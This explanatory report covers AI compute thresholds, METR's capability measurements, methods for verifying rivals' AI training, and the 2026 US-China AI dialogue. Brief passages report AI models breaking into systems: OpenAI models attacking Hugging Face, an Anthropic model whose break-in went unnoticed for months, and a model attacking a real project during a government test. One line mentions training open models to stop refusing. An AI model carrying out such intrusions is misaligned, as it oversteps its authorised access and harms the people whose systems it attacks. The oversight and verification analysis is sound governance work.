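Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a developer achieves in practice. Assume the following:

- The site has 100 megawatts for its computers, and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, so it holds about 66,700 chips.
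- Each chip can do 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of an H100 in a common number format.
- Utilisation is 35%.
- Training takes 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

Then

66,700 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.8 × 10^26 operations

This sets an upper limit on what the site could do under those assumptions, but it is not evidence that anyone did it. The operator may have used the same chips to answer customers' questions for those 90 days.

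Several laws and proposals use 10^26 training operations as the threshold for giving a model special attention. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Claude's training computation had typically been too high. Outsiders who base their estimates on hardware cannot see how efficiently a developer uses it.

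With the same assumptions about speed, utilisation and time, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could do 2.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is more than most of the year's Claude models needed for training, although the site has about one-eighteenth of the leader's capacity. Huawei would still need Anthropic's training methods to train a comparable model there.

The calculation also shows how small a hidden project could be. A developer would need about 37,000 chips and 55 megawatts to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, or 9,000 chips and 14 megawatts to reach it in a year. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts.

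According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. A law can use such a low threshold if it requires developers to report their own training runs. Regulators could not enforce it by satellite, because a year-long run of that size would need only about 900 chips.

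A single total also does not show how a developer used the computation. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 probably used less than a tenth as much computation as GPT-4o's initial training, yet it improved results far more per operation.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements based on monitoring computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models might not include the strongest ones, which could have needed several times 10^26. If he is right, monitoring large sites could still give warning of the most dangerous models, though for a shorter time, since better methods keep reducing the computation needed to match them.

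### METR's time horizons

Because computing power is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, researchers also test capabilities directly. METR, one of the organisations that OpenAI asked to examine the July attack, compares models with people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it should complete half the time. The length is how long a human expert needs, not how long the model runs. METR finds it like this:

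1. Skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records or estimates how long each task takes them.
2. The models attempt the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, because models usually fail more often as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In a simple version of this curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

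p = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. METR also estimates how steeply success falls, which this version leaves out. If h is 27 hours, the model has an 80% chance on tasks of about 7 hours, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A long time horizon therefore does not mean that anyone can leave the model alone with a day's work.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, though on easier tasks. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would grow tenfold in a year.

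The individual figures are rough. In January METR (2026) put the error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the strongest models, because it was running out of tasks hard enough to test them. Horizons were also 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires seeing and using a computer screen. In March METR (2026) added that correcting errors in the human times might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30%. Errors of this size matter little for the trend, because at the current pace halving the horizons would delay a given level by less than four months.

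Progress is harder to measure on tasks where no computer can check the answer. METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon is a good indicator of how fast AI is improving at software, but governments cannot use it to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

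### Testing a model without permission

Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's consent. A tester can download it, train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and repeat an experiment as often as the budget allows. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, having run the models on its own servers. Chinese researchers could download the same models and check the results, which matters because a rival government has an interest in what the tests show.

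A closed model is harder to test because outsiders have to send it questions through the developer's service. The developer can block an account that asks how to make a pathogen, or update the model halfway through a test. The service's filters may also hide an ability that would appear if someone stole the model or switched the filters off.

Chinese researchers monitor foreign models too. In November 2025 Concordia AI, the Chinese safety organisation, launched a public platform that tracks risks from frontier AI. Its first report covered 50 models from 15 Chinese, American and European developers, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia tests both what each model can do and how well its safeguards work, and combines the results, so a capable model with weak safeguards gets the worst rating.

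No government had to negotiate any of this. Chinese officials may also be more convinced by a finding that an American model is dangerous if it comes from a Chinese organisation. But Concordia AI relies heavily on published tests, whose questions may already be in the models' training data. A single risk score also depends on how much weight its designers give to safeguards that someone might remove.

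METR's public measurements and Concordia AI's platform cannot cover a model that only its developer can use. In November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the perplexity of such models, and Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response in December. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so a lower figure is better. A perplexity of ten means that the model's average uncertainty about the next piece of text is the same as for a choice between ten equally likely options.

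Pachocki proposed that developers set common limits based partly on this measure, and pass each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing the figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan welcomed the exchange but warned that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore stay below the limit and still make its model much more capable. For now, outsiders also have to trust both companies' figures.

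### METR inside Anthropic

Public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that finding this out requires direct evidence from inside the companies. A government may care more about the size of this speedup than about any single test score, because it affects how long everyone has to prepare.

Anthropic had assessed the subject itself in a risk report in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its models, and METR objected to the small sample, the imprecise questions and the way the survey presented them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

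METR, which had access to internal data, then found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders could have measured some of the improvement from released models, but they would have had little basis for judging its cause.

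Readers can check much less of this than METR could. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding secrets that might help competitors move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that redactions had occurred, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

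Those terms make it harder for a company to hide a bad result, since METR can tell readers that something important is missing, but they do not help anyone who disagrees with METR's interpretation. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible meanings, so a second group might have reached a different figure. In the Cold War seismic trials, every participating country could examine the data and draw its own conclusions, whereas a Chinese official reading METR's assessment has to trust an American non-profit that saw what an American company allowed it to see.

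Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that each developer track how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its own risk assessors, so that they can monitor these figures and report incidents. This monitoring would be continuous, unlike a single assessment, but Anthropic could still end it.

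### Checking what a rival claims

If two rival countries each promised not to train a model above a certain size, neither would accept the other's word or let foreign inspectors copy its best model. Verification researchers look for evidence that can satisfy inspectors without revealing the model's secrets.

Arms controllers have solved similar problems with physical measurements. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that AI has no equivalent test for harmful behaviour. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but their methods are too immature to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

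Computing power is more promising because it leaves physical traces. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board makes this case in a brief on verifying frontier AI. According to CADE's summary of the brief, *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, outsiders could soon verify how much computing power a developer uses and for what, where the computers are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed safety procedures. The board recommends starting with computing power and working towards chips with verification built in.

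In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one way for outsiders to monitor AI development. It relies on a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the part of the model it is working on.
2. Inspectors choose chips at random and collect their fingerprints.
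3. The developer provides a record of the training run that produced them, including the data and settings, inside a facility that both sides trust.
4. The inspectors repeat a few short pieces of the training and check that they get the same fingerprints.

The inspectors would not need to visit every chip. If a secret run uses 5% of the chips at a site and they check 60 at random, the chance of picking at least one from that run is

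1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The inspectors can only sample chips they know about. The developer could hide a training run in a small, undeclared data centre, so this method would have to be combined with satellite images and records of chip sales. Repeating the training exactly is also difficult, since small rounding differences between chips can change the result.

Dong recommends tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry means changing all the later ones. This protects existing entries but cannot show that the developer recorded everything. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected area of a chip and produces a signed statement identifying the program. An inspector could then confirm that the agreed safety test ran on the agreed model, without seeing the model itself.

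| Method | What it could establish | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | A site's approximate capacity | In use | Small sites, unknown users |
| Chip sales and customer records | Who owns or rents chips | Usable with companies' help | Smuggling and false names |
| Audits and whistle-blowers | Whether staff followed procedures | In use in a few companies | The host controls access |
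| Tamper-evident records | That nobody altered the record | The mathematics is mature, shared standards are not | Missing entries |
| Confidential computing | Which program ran on which model | On sale, but not proven against a hostile state | The owner can tamper with the hardware |
| Cryptographic proof | That a particular model gave a particular answer | Works for small models | Far too much computation for frontier training |
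| Fingerprints from chips | That a training run was as declared | Research stage | Undeclared chips |
| Chips with built-in verification | How a developer used its computing power | Early designs, not widely available | Rivals may suspect hidden surveillance |
| Jointly run data centres | That both sides saw the same work | Proposed | Few governments would share the building |

Existing methods can establish the size of a site or what a company chose to show. Methods that might give a rival satisfactory evidence of how a developer trained a model still need years of engineering or more access than any government has granted. For chips with built-in checks, rivals would also have to agree on who makes and audits them. The Chinese government would probably not accept an American device that it could not take apart, and the US government would be just as wary of a Chinese one.

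Even a method that works now could become outdated. Dong argues that verification must be continuous and designed jointly, partly because developers update their models quickly. Kaplan's disclosure adds a reason to hurry. If developers need less and less computation to build a dangerous model, inspectors who can only find large data centres will miss a growing share of these models.

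## Have these efforts changed what governments do?

Inspectors could check a rival's data centres only if both governments let them in, and the United States and China have agreed to much less than that. They have promised to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. AI scientists from the two countries had been meeting privately for almost three years by then, so it is tempting to give them the credit. That claim is convincing only if it meets three conditions:

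1. Officials adopted the content of a scientific proposal. Interest in the same topic is too little.
2. Someone can trace how the idea reached the officials, for example through a document or a person who worked with both groups.
3. Other causes do not explain the change as well.

The 1994 sulphur limits meet all three criteria fairly well, because the cuts, which differed by country, came from a model that scientists had built for the negotiators.

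### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Date | What the two governments did | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials discussed AI in Geneva | The presidents' promise of talks in November 2023, the Beijing red lines in March 2024 |
| May 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to resume talks | The release of Anthropic's Mythos in April |
| 20 September 2026 | Senior economic officials discussed AI in New York | The July attack on Hugging Face, an American accusation of AI theft on 8 September |
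| 25 September 2026 | The White House announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel | Xi's state visit and talks on tariffs |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen | New American chip restrictions on 16 November |

The Geneva meeting lasted a day and produced no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. No second round followed under President Biden, although he and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

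Accounts of the May 2026 summit differ. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) describes an agreement to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it. Little happened in public until 20 September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026).

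Five days later the White House announced that both governments had accepted the idea and would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed the deal in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) but continued to write "artificial intelligence".

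### Did the November round take place?

Both governments said the next round would take place in or by November. China's commerce ministry counts the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which would make the November round the second. On 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The second round was still pending a week later.

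By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the round had happened. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was a conversation between presidents, not a meeting of officials to compare test methods. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

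The Americans reported one result. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying at one point that the agreement covers "any military decisions" and at another that it covers only a "major military operation". The narrower version would allow many smaller attacks without human involvement, and neither government has published a text that shows which version is correct.

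### What if the channel had existed in July?

The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test case. OpenAI did not publicly identify its own models as the source until 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. American officials could not have warned China about a runaway American model until OpenAI told them about it, and state incident-reporting laws probably did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. The delay could have been much longer, since Anthropic took about seven months to notice a break-in by one of its own models.

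Officials would then have had to decide whether the attack qualified. A break-in at a New York company might not threaten China's national security, even if Chinese developers use its website. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. The two governments also have not said who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

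A communication channel also works only if someone answers. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and China's defence minister declined a call in 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that such a channel would be easy to set up but that the two countries may not use it well. He added that the plan leaves out the private sector.

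Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful. He thought the channel could work without deep trust, as long as both countries accept that they are vulnerable. In his view, it needs named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. Scientists could supply much of this. Bucknall and colleagues judged a common definition of an AI incident to be among the least risky subjects for rivals to work on together.

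### Scientists, incidents or trade?

These measures partly match the scientists' proposals. At the IDAIS meeting in Venice, scientists asked for an international body to prepare for AI emergencies, and an alert channel between two countries is a small step in that direction. Exchanging methods for testing models before release is closer to what they wanted. But none of the five Beijing red lines appears in anything the two governments have announced. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

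An alert channel is also an obvious idea, since Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and any official who knew of it could have suggested one for AI. The promise about military decisions is similarly weak evidence that these efforts changed policy. American and Chinese experts had discussed military AI in Track 2 talks since 2019, but the United States, Britain and France had already pledged in 2022 to keep nuclear decisions under human control.

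It is even harder to trace how the scientists' ideas might have reached governments. The more promising links are on the Chinese side. Fu Ying, who signed three IDAIS statements, was the founding chair of the Tsinghua centre where Sun works, and Ya-Qin Zhang, an IDAIS founder, has claimed that China's government uses the statements as a reference. But the United States proposed the alert system, and no public record connects the scientists to the American officials who drafted it. Bessent and He Lifeng, who handle economic policy, held the first dialogue within their regular trade talks. The outsider with the most visible access was Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who attended the Beijing and Washington summits.

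Events explain the timing better than the scientists' efforts do. IDAIS had published its red lines in March 2024, yet official AI talks lapsed for two years after the one meeting in Geneva. Then Anthropic released Mythos, and Chow reports that its ability to carry out cyberattacks alarmed officials in both countries. The presidents took up AI again the following month. The July attack also came before the American proposal for an alert system, as one would expect if incidents were prompting governments to act.

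Trade bargaining probably affected the form of the agreement more than its subject. The White House announced the channel together with tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American coal, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Leaders who want a successful summit look for things they can both sign, and a channel with no defined duties commits them to very little. That explains why AI fitted into the package, but not why the two sides chose it over another trade item, such as larger coal purchases.

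These causes can work together. An alarming AI model might have led officials to listen to the scientists when they hadn't before, as Haas's theory would predict. Showing this would require minutes, drafts or officials' recollections. Many of the scientists would welcome the alert channel, but there is little evidence that they caused it.

### China builds a counterpart

The link between scientists and government is easier to see in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and party documents. Guest had earlier co-written the advice on how to run AI safety dialogues, so he is not a neutral judge of whether they work.

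CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. This structure spared the government from choosing one over the others. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its leading figures include Fu Ying and Andrew Yao, another founder of IDAIS.

Singer and colleagues describe a gradual process that began in the late 2010s, when a few Chinese scientists started to worry about AI safety. Chinese experts then attended the Bletchley summit in 2023, and some signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. This made the subject more respectable in China. After Britain and the United States founded their AI safety institutes, a well-connected group in China designed a body that could talk to them.

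| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| People active in international dialogues have leading roles in CnAISDA | Documented |
| It represents China in talks with foreign institutes | Documented |
| The government supports it | Its leaders say so credibly, but the exact relationship is unclear |
| The dialogues helped bring it about | Inferred from the people involved and the order of events |
| The government backs it mainly to gain a place in global discussions | Inferred by Singer and colleagues |
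| It has influenced China's leaders | Suggested by a speech of Xi's, not established |

This case comes closest to meeting the three conditions. The same people appear in the meetings and in the new institution, and the idea of a safety institute clearly came from abroad, though at least as much from foreign governments as from foreign scientists. A government that saw other countries forming a network of institutes might have wanted its own even if Yao and Fu Ying had never gone to an IDAIS meeting.

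China's version also did less than the original. As of June 2025, when Singer and colleagues wrote, CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test frontier models itself, although several of its members did. Singer and colleagues found that it had not yet led to substantive safety policies at home, particularly on rigorous testing of Chinese models.

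### AI company employees ask for a slower pace

In the United States, the more visible pressure in 2026 came from employees of AI companies. On 28 July, more than 1,100 of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors.

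Their employers responded sooner than the government did. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a widely read essay calling for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei's sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes a law requiring frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

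Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimated effect is small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and the delay does not stop its competitors.

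There is stronger evidence that the letter influenced the executives than that the scientists' dialogues influenced Bessent. Amodei used the letter's word "pace", and companies depend on the researchers who signed. But the July incidents could have prompted both the employees and their employers to act, so the order of events proves little. The employees addressed the letter to the US government, which has not announced the effort they wanted.

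### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that regulated companies shape the rules to favour themselves. An established company with billions in revenue can gain from a rule that makes it pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators, because it can easily afford them, while the same requirements might ruin a smaller competitor.

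How far this applies depends on who has to comply. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 training operations. A chip that can do 10^15 operations per second, at 35% utilisation, would need

10^25 / (0.35 × 10^15) ≈ 2.9 × 10^10 seconds, or about 8 million hours

At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, the training run costs about $20 million. At 10^26 operations, it would cost about $200 million. Most start-ups would be exempt under either threshold, but a mid-sized rival that spends $50 million on a run would be covered only by the lower one. The lower threshold is better for catching dangerous models that need little computation, and it also puts more of Anthropic's competitors under the rules.

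Sacks's charge is weaker against the government's power to block training, because that power would probably affect the companies with the strongest models first. It is also weaker against the employees' letter, although many employees own shares in their companies. Amodei may want both safer AI and a commercial advantage, so his motives do not show whether the rules are good. It matters more whether someone independent of the companies sets the thresholds and appoints the evaluators.

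### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI on the same day as Amodei's proposal. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would seek the compact in 2027 through its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Countries would agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

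Much of this matches what scientists had asked for. The Oxford IDAIS statement called for independent audits, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus covers human oversight and incident reporting. In Britain, scientists also have unusually direct links to ministers. The government employs researchers in its AI Security Institute and commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. These links make scientific influence plausible, but the institute had also seen a model attack a real software project during its own test in July, which would have worried even a government with no interest in IDAIS.

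In September, a parliamentary committee called for a British AI law, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The compact could lay the groundwork for such a law or become an excuse to delay it.

It also needs the United States, which, Stan reports, has asked the G20 not to govern AI. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed dialogue with China but said that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules. The American government may accept a warning system between two powers and still reject a G20-wide compact, even a non-binding one.

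### Are the talks a cover for something else?

Sceptics suspect that official AI talks serve propaganda, intelligence gathering or delay. There is some evidence of propaganda, since both governments can look responsible while giving up little. China gained a seat in international discussions through CnAISDA without committing to test its own models. Bessent listed the military agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip, although nobody has published its terms.

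China has objected to measures that would stop it from catching up, so American critics may fear that it will use talks to gain time or win softer export controls. So far the controls have not softened. The Commerce Department tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Talks may be more likely to delay safety rules than to weaken export controls, since either government can respond to demands for limits by pointing to the next round of talks.

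Former American officials who worked on China accept part of the charge about intelligence and defend the talks as a way to gather it. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in San Francisco in July that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She argued that if America stayed away, it would lose the chance to learn what China's weaknesses are, "much less how to exploit" them. Chu has long experience with Chinese officials, but not with the AI talks themselves. Her argument gives American security officials a reason to keep talking even if they doubt that China cares about safety, but it would also give Chinese officials who heard it a good reason to reveal as little as possible.

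An exchange can be useful even when the motives behind it are mixed. The American seismometers in Kazakhstan suited Gorbachev's campaign against nuclear testing, but their measurements also helped settle a scientific dispute. The AI dialogue has not yet produced anything that outsiders could use in the same way, though a published definition of an incident would be a modest start.

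## What makes scientist-led efforts last?

American and Chinese officials stopped discussing AI for two years after their first meeting in Geneva, and their new dialogue could lapse too. Scientist-led projects can also lose their founders or funding. They last if people keep using their work after such changes, or after relations between governments worsen.

Survival alone is a weaker test of a scientific committee's success than whether members accept its advice. The International Whaling Commission has had a scientific committee since 1951, but Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018) point out in *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* that most of the commission's members reject the committee's advice on commercial whaling, the main question it exists to answer.

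### Relevant, credible and fair

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, argue that people act on scientific information only if they find it good enough in three respects:

- Salience: it bears on a choice they face and reaches them in time.
- Credibility: they believe the facts and trust the people or methods behind them.
- Legitimacy: they think its producers worked fairly and considered their interests and circumstances.

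A high score on two of these does not make up for a very low score on the third. The 1995 Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions of little interest to the governments it was written for, and they largely ignored it.

Some of the evidence comes from the American Great Plains, where farmers have been pumping too much water from a huge aquifer. In southwest Nebraska, a local water district and the county's agricultural adviser have brought farmers, officials and scientists together since the 1970s to build computer models of the aquifer. The farmers and officials choose the questions, such as what would happen if the district capped pumping or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal geologists do the complex modelling and have other experts review it, while the district's own technicians measure the wells. Several districts in Texas also wanted to limit pumping by the late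 1990s, but they had few links with researchers and no model that could persuade local people that limits were worthwhile or show which limits would work best.

The comparison supports the theory, although Texas law also gives landowners unusually strong rights to the water under their land, which would make it harder to win support for limits whichever model was used. A bigger weakness is that Cash and colleagues do not say how much salience, credibility or legitimacy is enough, so anyone can explain a failure afterwards by picking the quality that seems to have been missing.

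The three qualities can also conflict. If officials help choose the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect political influence.

*Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* argues that the list mainly reflects scientists' views. It draws on more than seventy interviews with policymakers, mostly about urban water, and proposes applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead. Applicability and timing are close to salience, but none of the four covers fairness. That may be because a city's water managers seldom have to rely on a rival's scientists, whereas governments negotiating about nuclear tests or AI do.

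### When governments follow the advice

Governments may reject even good scientific advice for economic or political reasons. Andresen and colleagues compared six environmental regimes, which are the rules and procedures countries set up to deal with a shared problem. Four were global, covering the ozone layer, climate change, biodiversity and whaling. Governments' decisions followed the scientific advice only in the ozone regime.

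Scientists agreed about the ozone problem and largely agreed about climate change and biodiversity, but the ozone layer was easier to protect because few companies made the harmful chemicals and substitutes were available. Poorer countries received money and ten extra years to comply. Cutting greenhouse gases affects energy, trade and economic growth, so far more people have a reason to resist. Whaling divides countries over values, so scientific advice has even less influence. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission banned all commercial whaling, although its scientific committee had recommended a more selective approach.

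Andresen and colleagues conclude that the design of a scientific committee matters but seldom decides the outcome. They also find that scientists have the most influence early, when they put a problem on the agenda, and lose some of it as politicians take over. A scientific body therefore needs to offer governments something useful after its first warning if it wants them to keep using its work.

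### Sixty years of clean spacecraft

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), which an international council of scientific unions founded in 1958, offers rules for planetary protection. These are meant to keep Earth's microbes off other worlds and to protect Earth from anything harmful that a spacecraft might bring back. In 1964 COSPAR recommended that the chance of even one living microbe aboard a planetary lander should be below one in 10,000. At that level, 100 landers would together have a chance of only

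1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 1%

of carrying any.

Governments followed in 1967 with Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty. It obliges them to avoid "harmful contamination" in a single sentence that does not explain how. COSPAR (2026) provides the details in a voluntary policy, which works roughly like this:

1. A mission's planners state where the spacecraft is going and whether it will fly past, orbit, land or return.
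2. Experts place the mission in one of five categories, depending on the target's importance for research on the origin of life and the risk of contamination.
3. The category determines the precautions. A trip to an unpromising asteroid needs little or nothing, while a Mars lander needs clean assembly and a limit on microbes.
4. For Mars missions, technicians heat samples to 80°C for 15 minutes, keep the survivors at 32°C for 72 hours and count what grows. Agencies can compare their results because they all use the same test.
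5. The planners report what they did.

COSPAR keeps revising the rules. The version it approved in November 2025 extends strict precautions from two icy moons, Europa and Enceladus, to all large, round bodies covered mainly in ice, unless a mission's planners can justify a lower category. The main indicator of contamination risk is now a temperature above −28°C, because no known organism from Earth can reproduce below that. The previous indicator, liquid water, was less reliable because some salty water stays liquid below −40°C but is uninhabitable. COSPAR wants these worlds protected for 1,000 years.

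About half the members of the panel that maintains the policy represent space agencies, and the rest are independent scientists. COSPAR's 2026 list of members includes people from NASA and the Chinese and Russian space agencies, despite the war in Ukraine and an American law that restricts NASA's dealings with China. Representatives of 11 agencies attended a meeting in Athens in January 2026. The chair and vice-chairs may not represent an agency and normally serve at most two four-year terms.

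The panel itself needs little money. Host organisations help with its meetings, as the UK Space Agency did in London in 2024, and space agencies pay the main expense, which is cleaning their own spacecraft. They have an interest in doing so because microbes from Earth could ruin their search for life on Mars, and because they need an accepted way to show that they are obeying the treaty.

The system has less control over people outside the agencies. In 2019 a private Israeli lander crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of tardigrades, which are tiny and very hardy animals. An American foundation had put them aboard without telling the authorities. Governments are responsible for private missions under the treaty, but they could not supervise cargo they did not know about.

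### Pugwash after the Cold War

The Pugwash conferences are slightly older than COSPAR but have never produced anything so practical. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, held the first one in July 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for it. The meetings continued through the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, and the organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders.

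Pugwash's influence is disputed, as the example of missile defence shows. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against missiles would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overcome them. Soviet participants at first disagreed, but in 1972 their government signed a treaty that limited such defences. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in 1999 that these contacts had helped change Soviet thinking. A sceptic can reply that missile defences were expensive and unreliable anyway, and that the US defence secretary had made the same argument directly to the Soviet premier in 1967.

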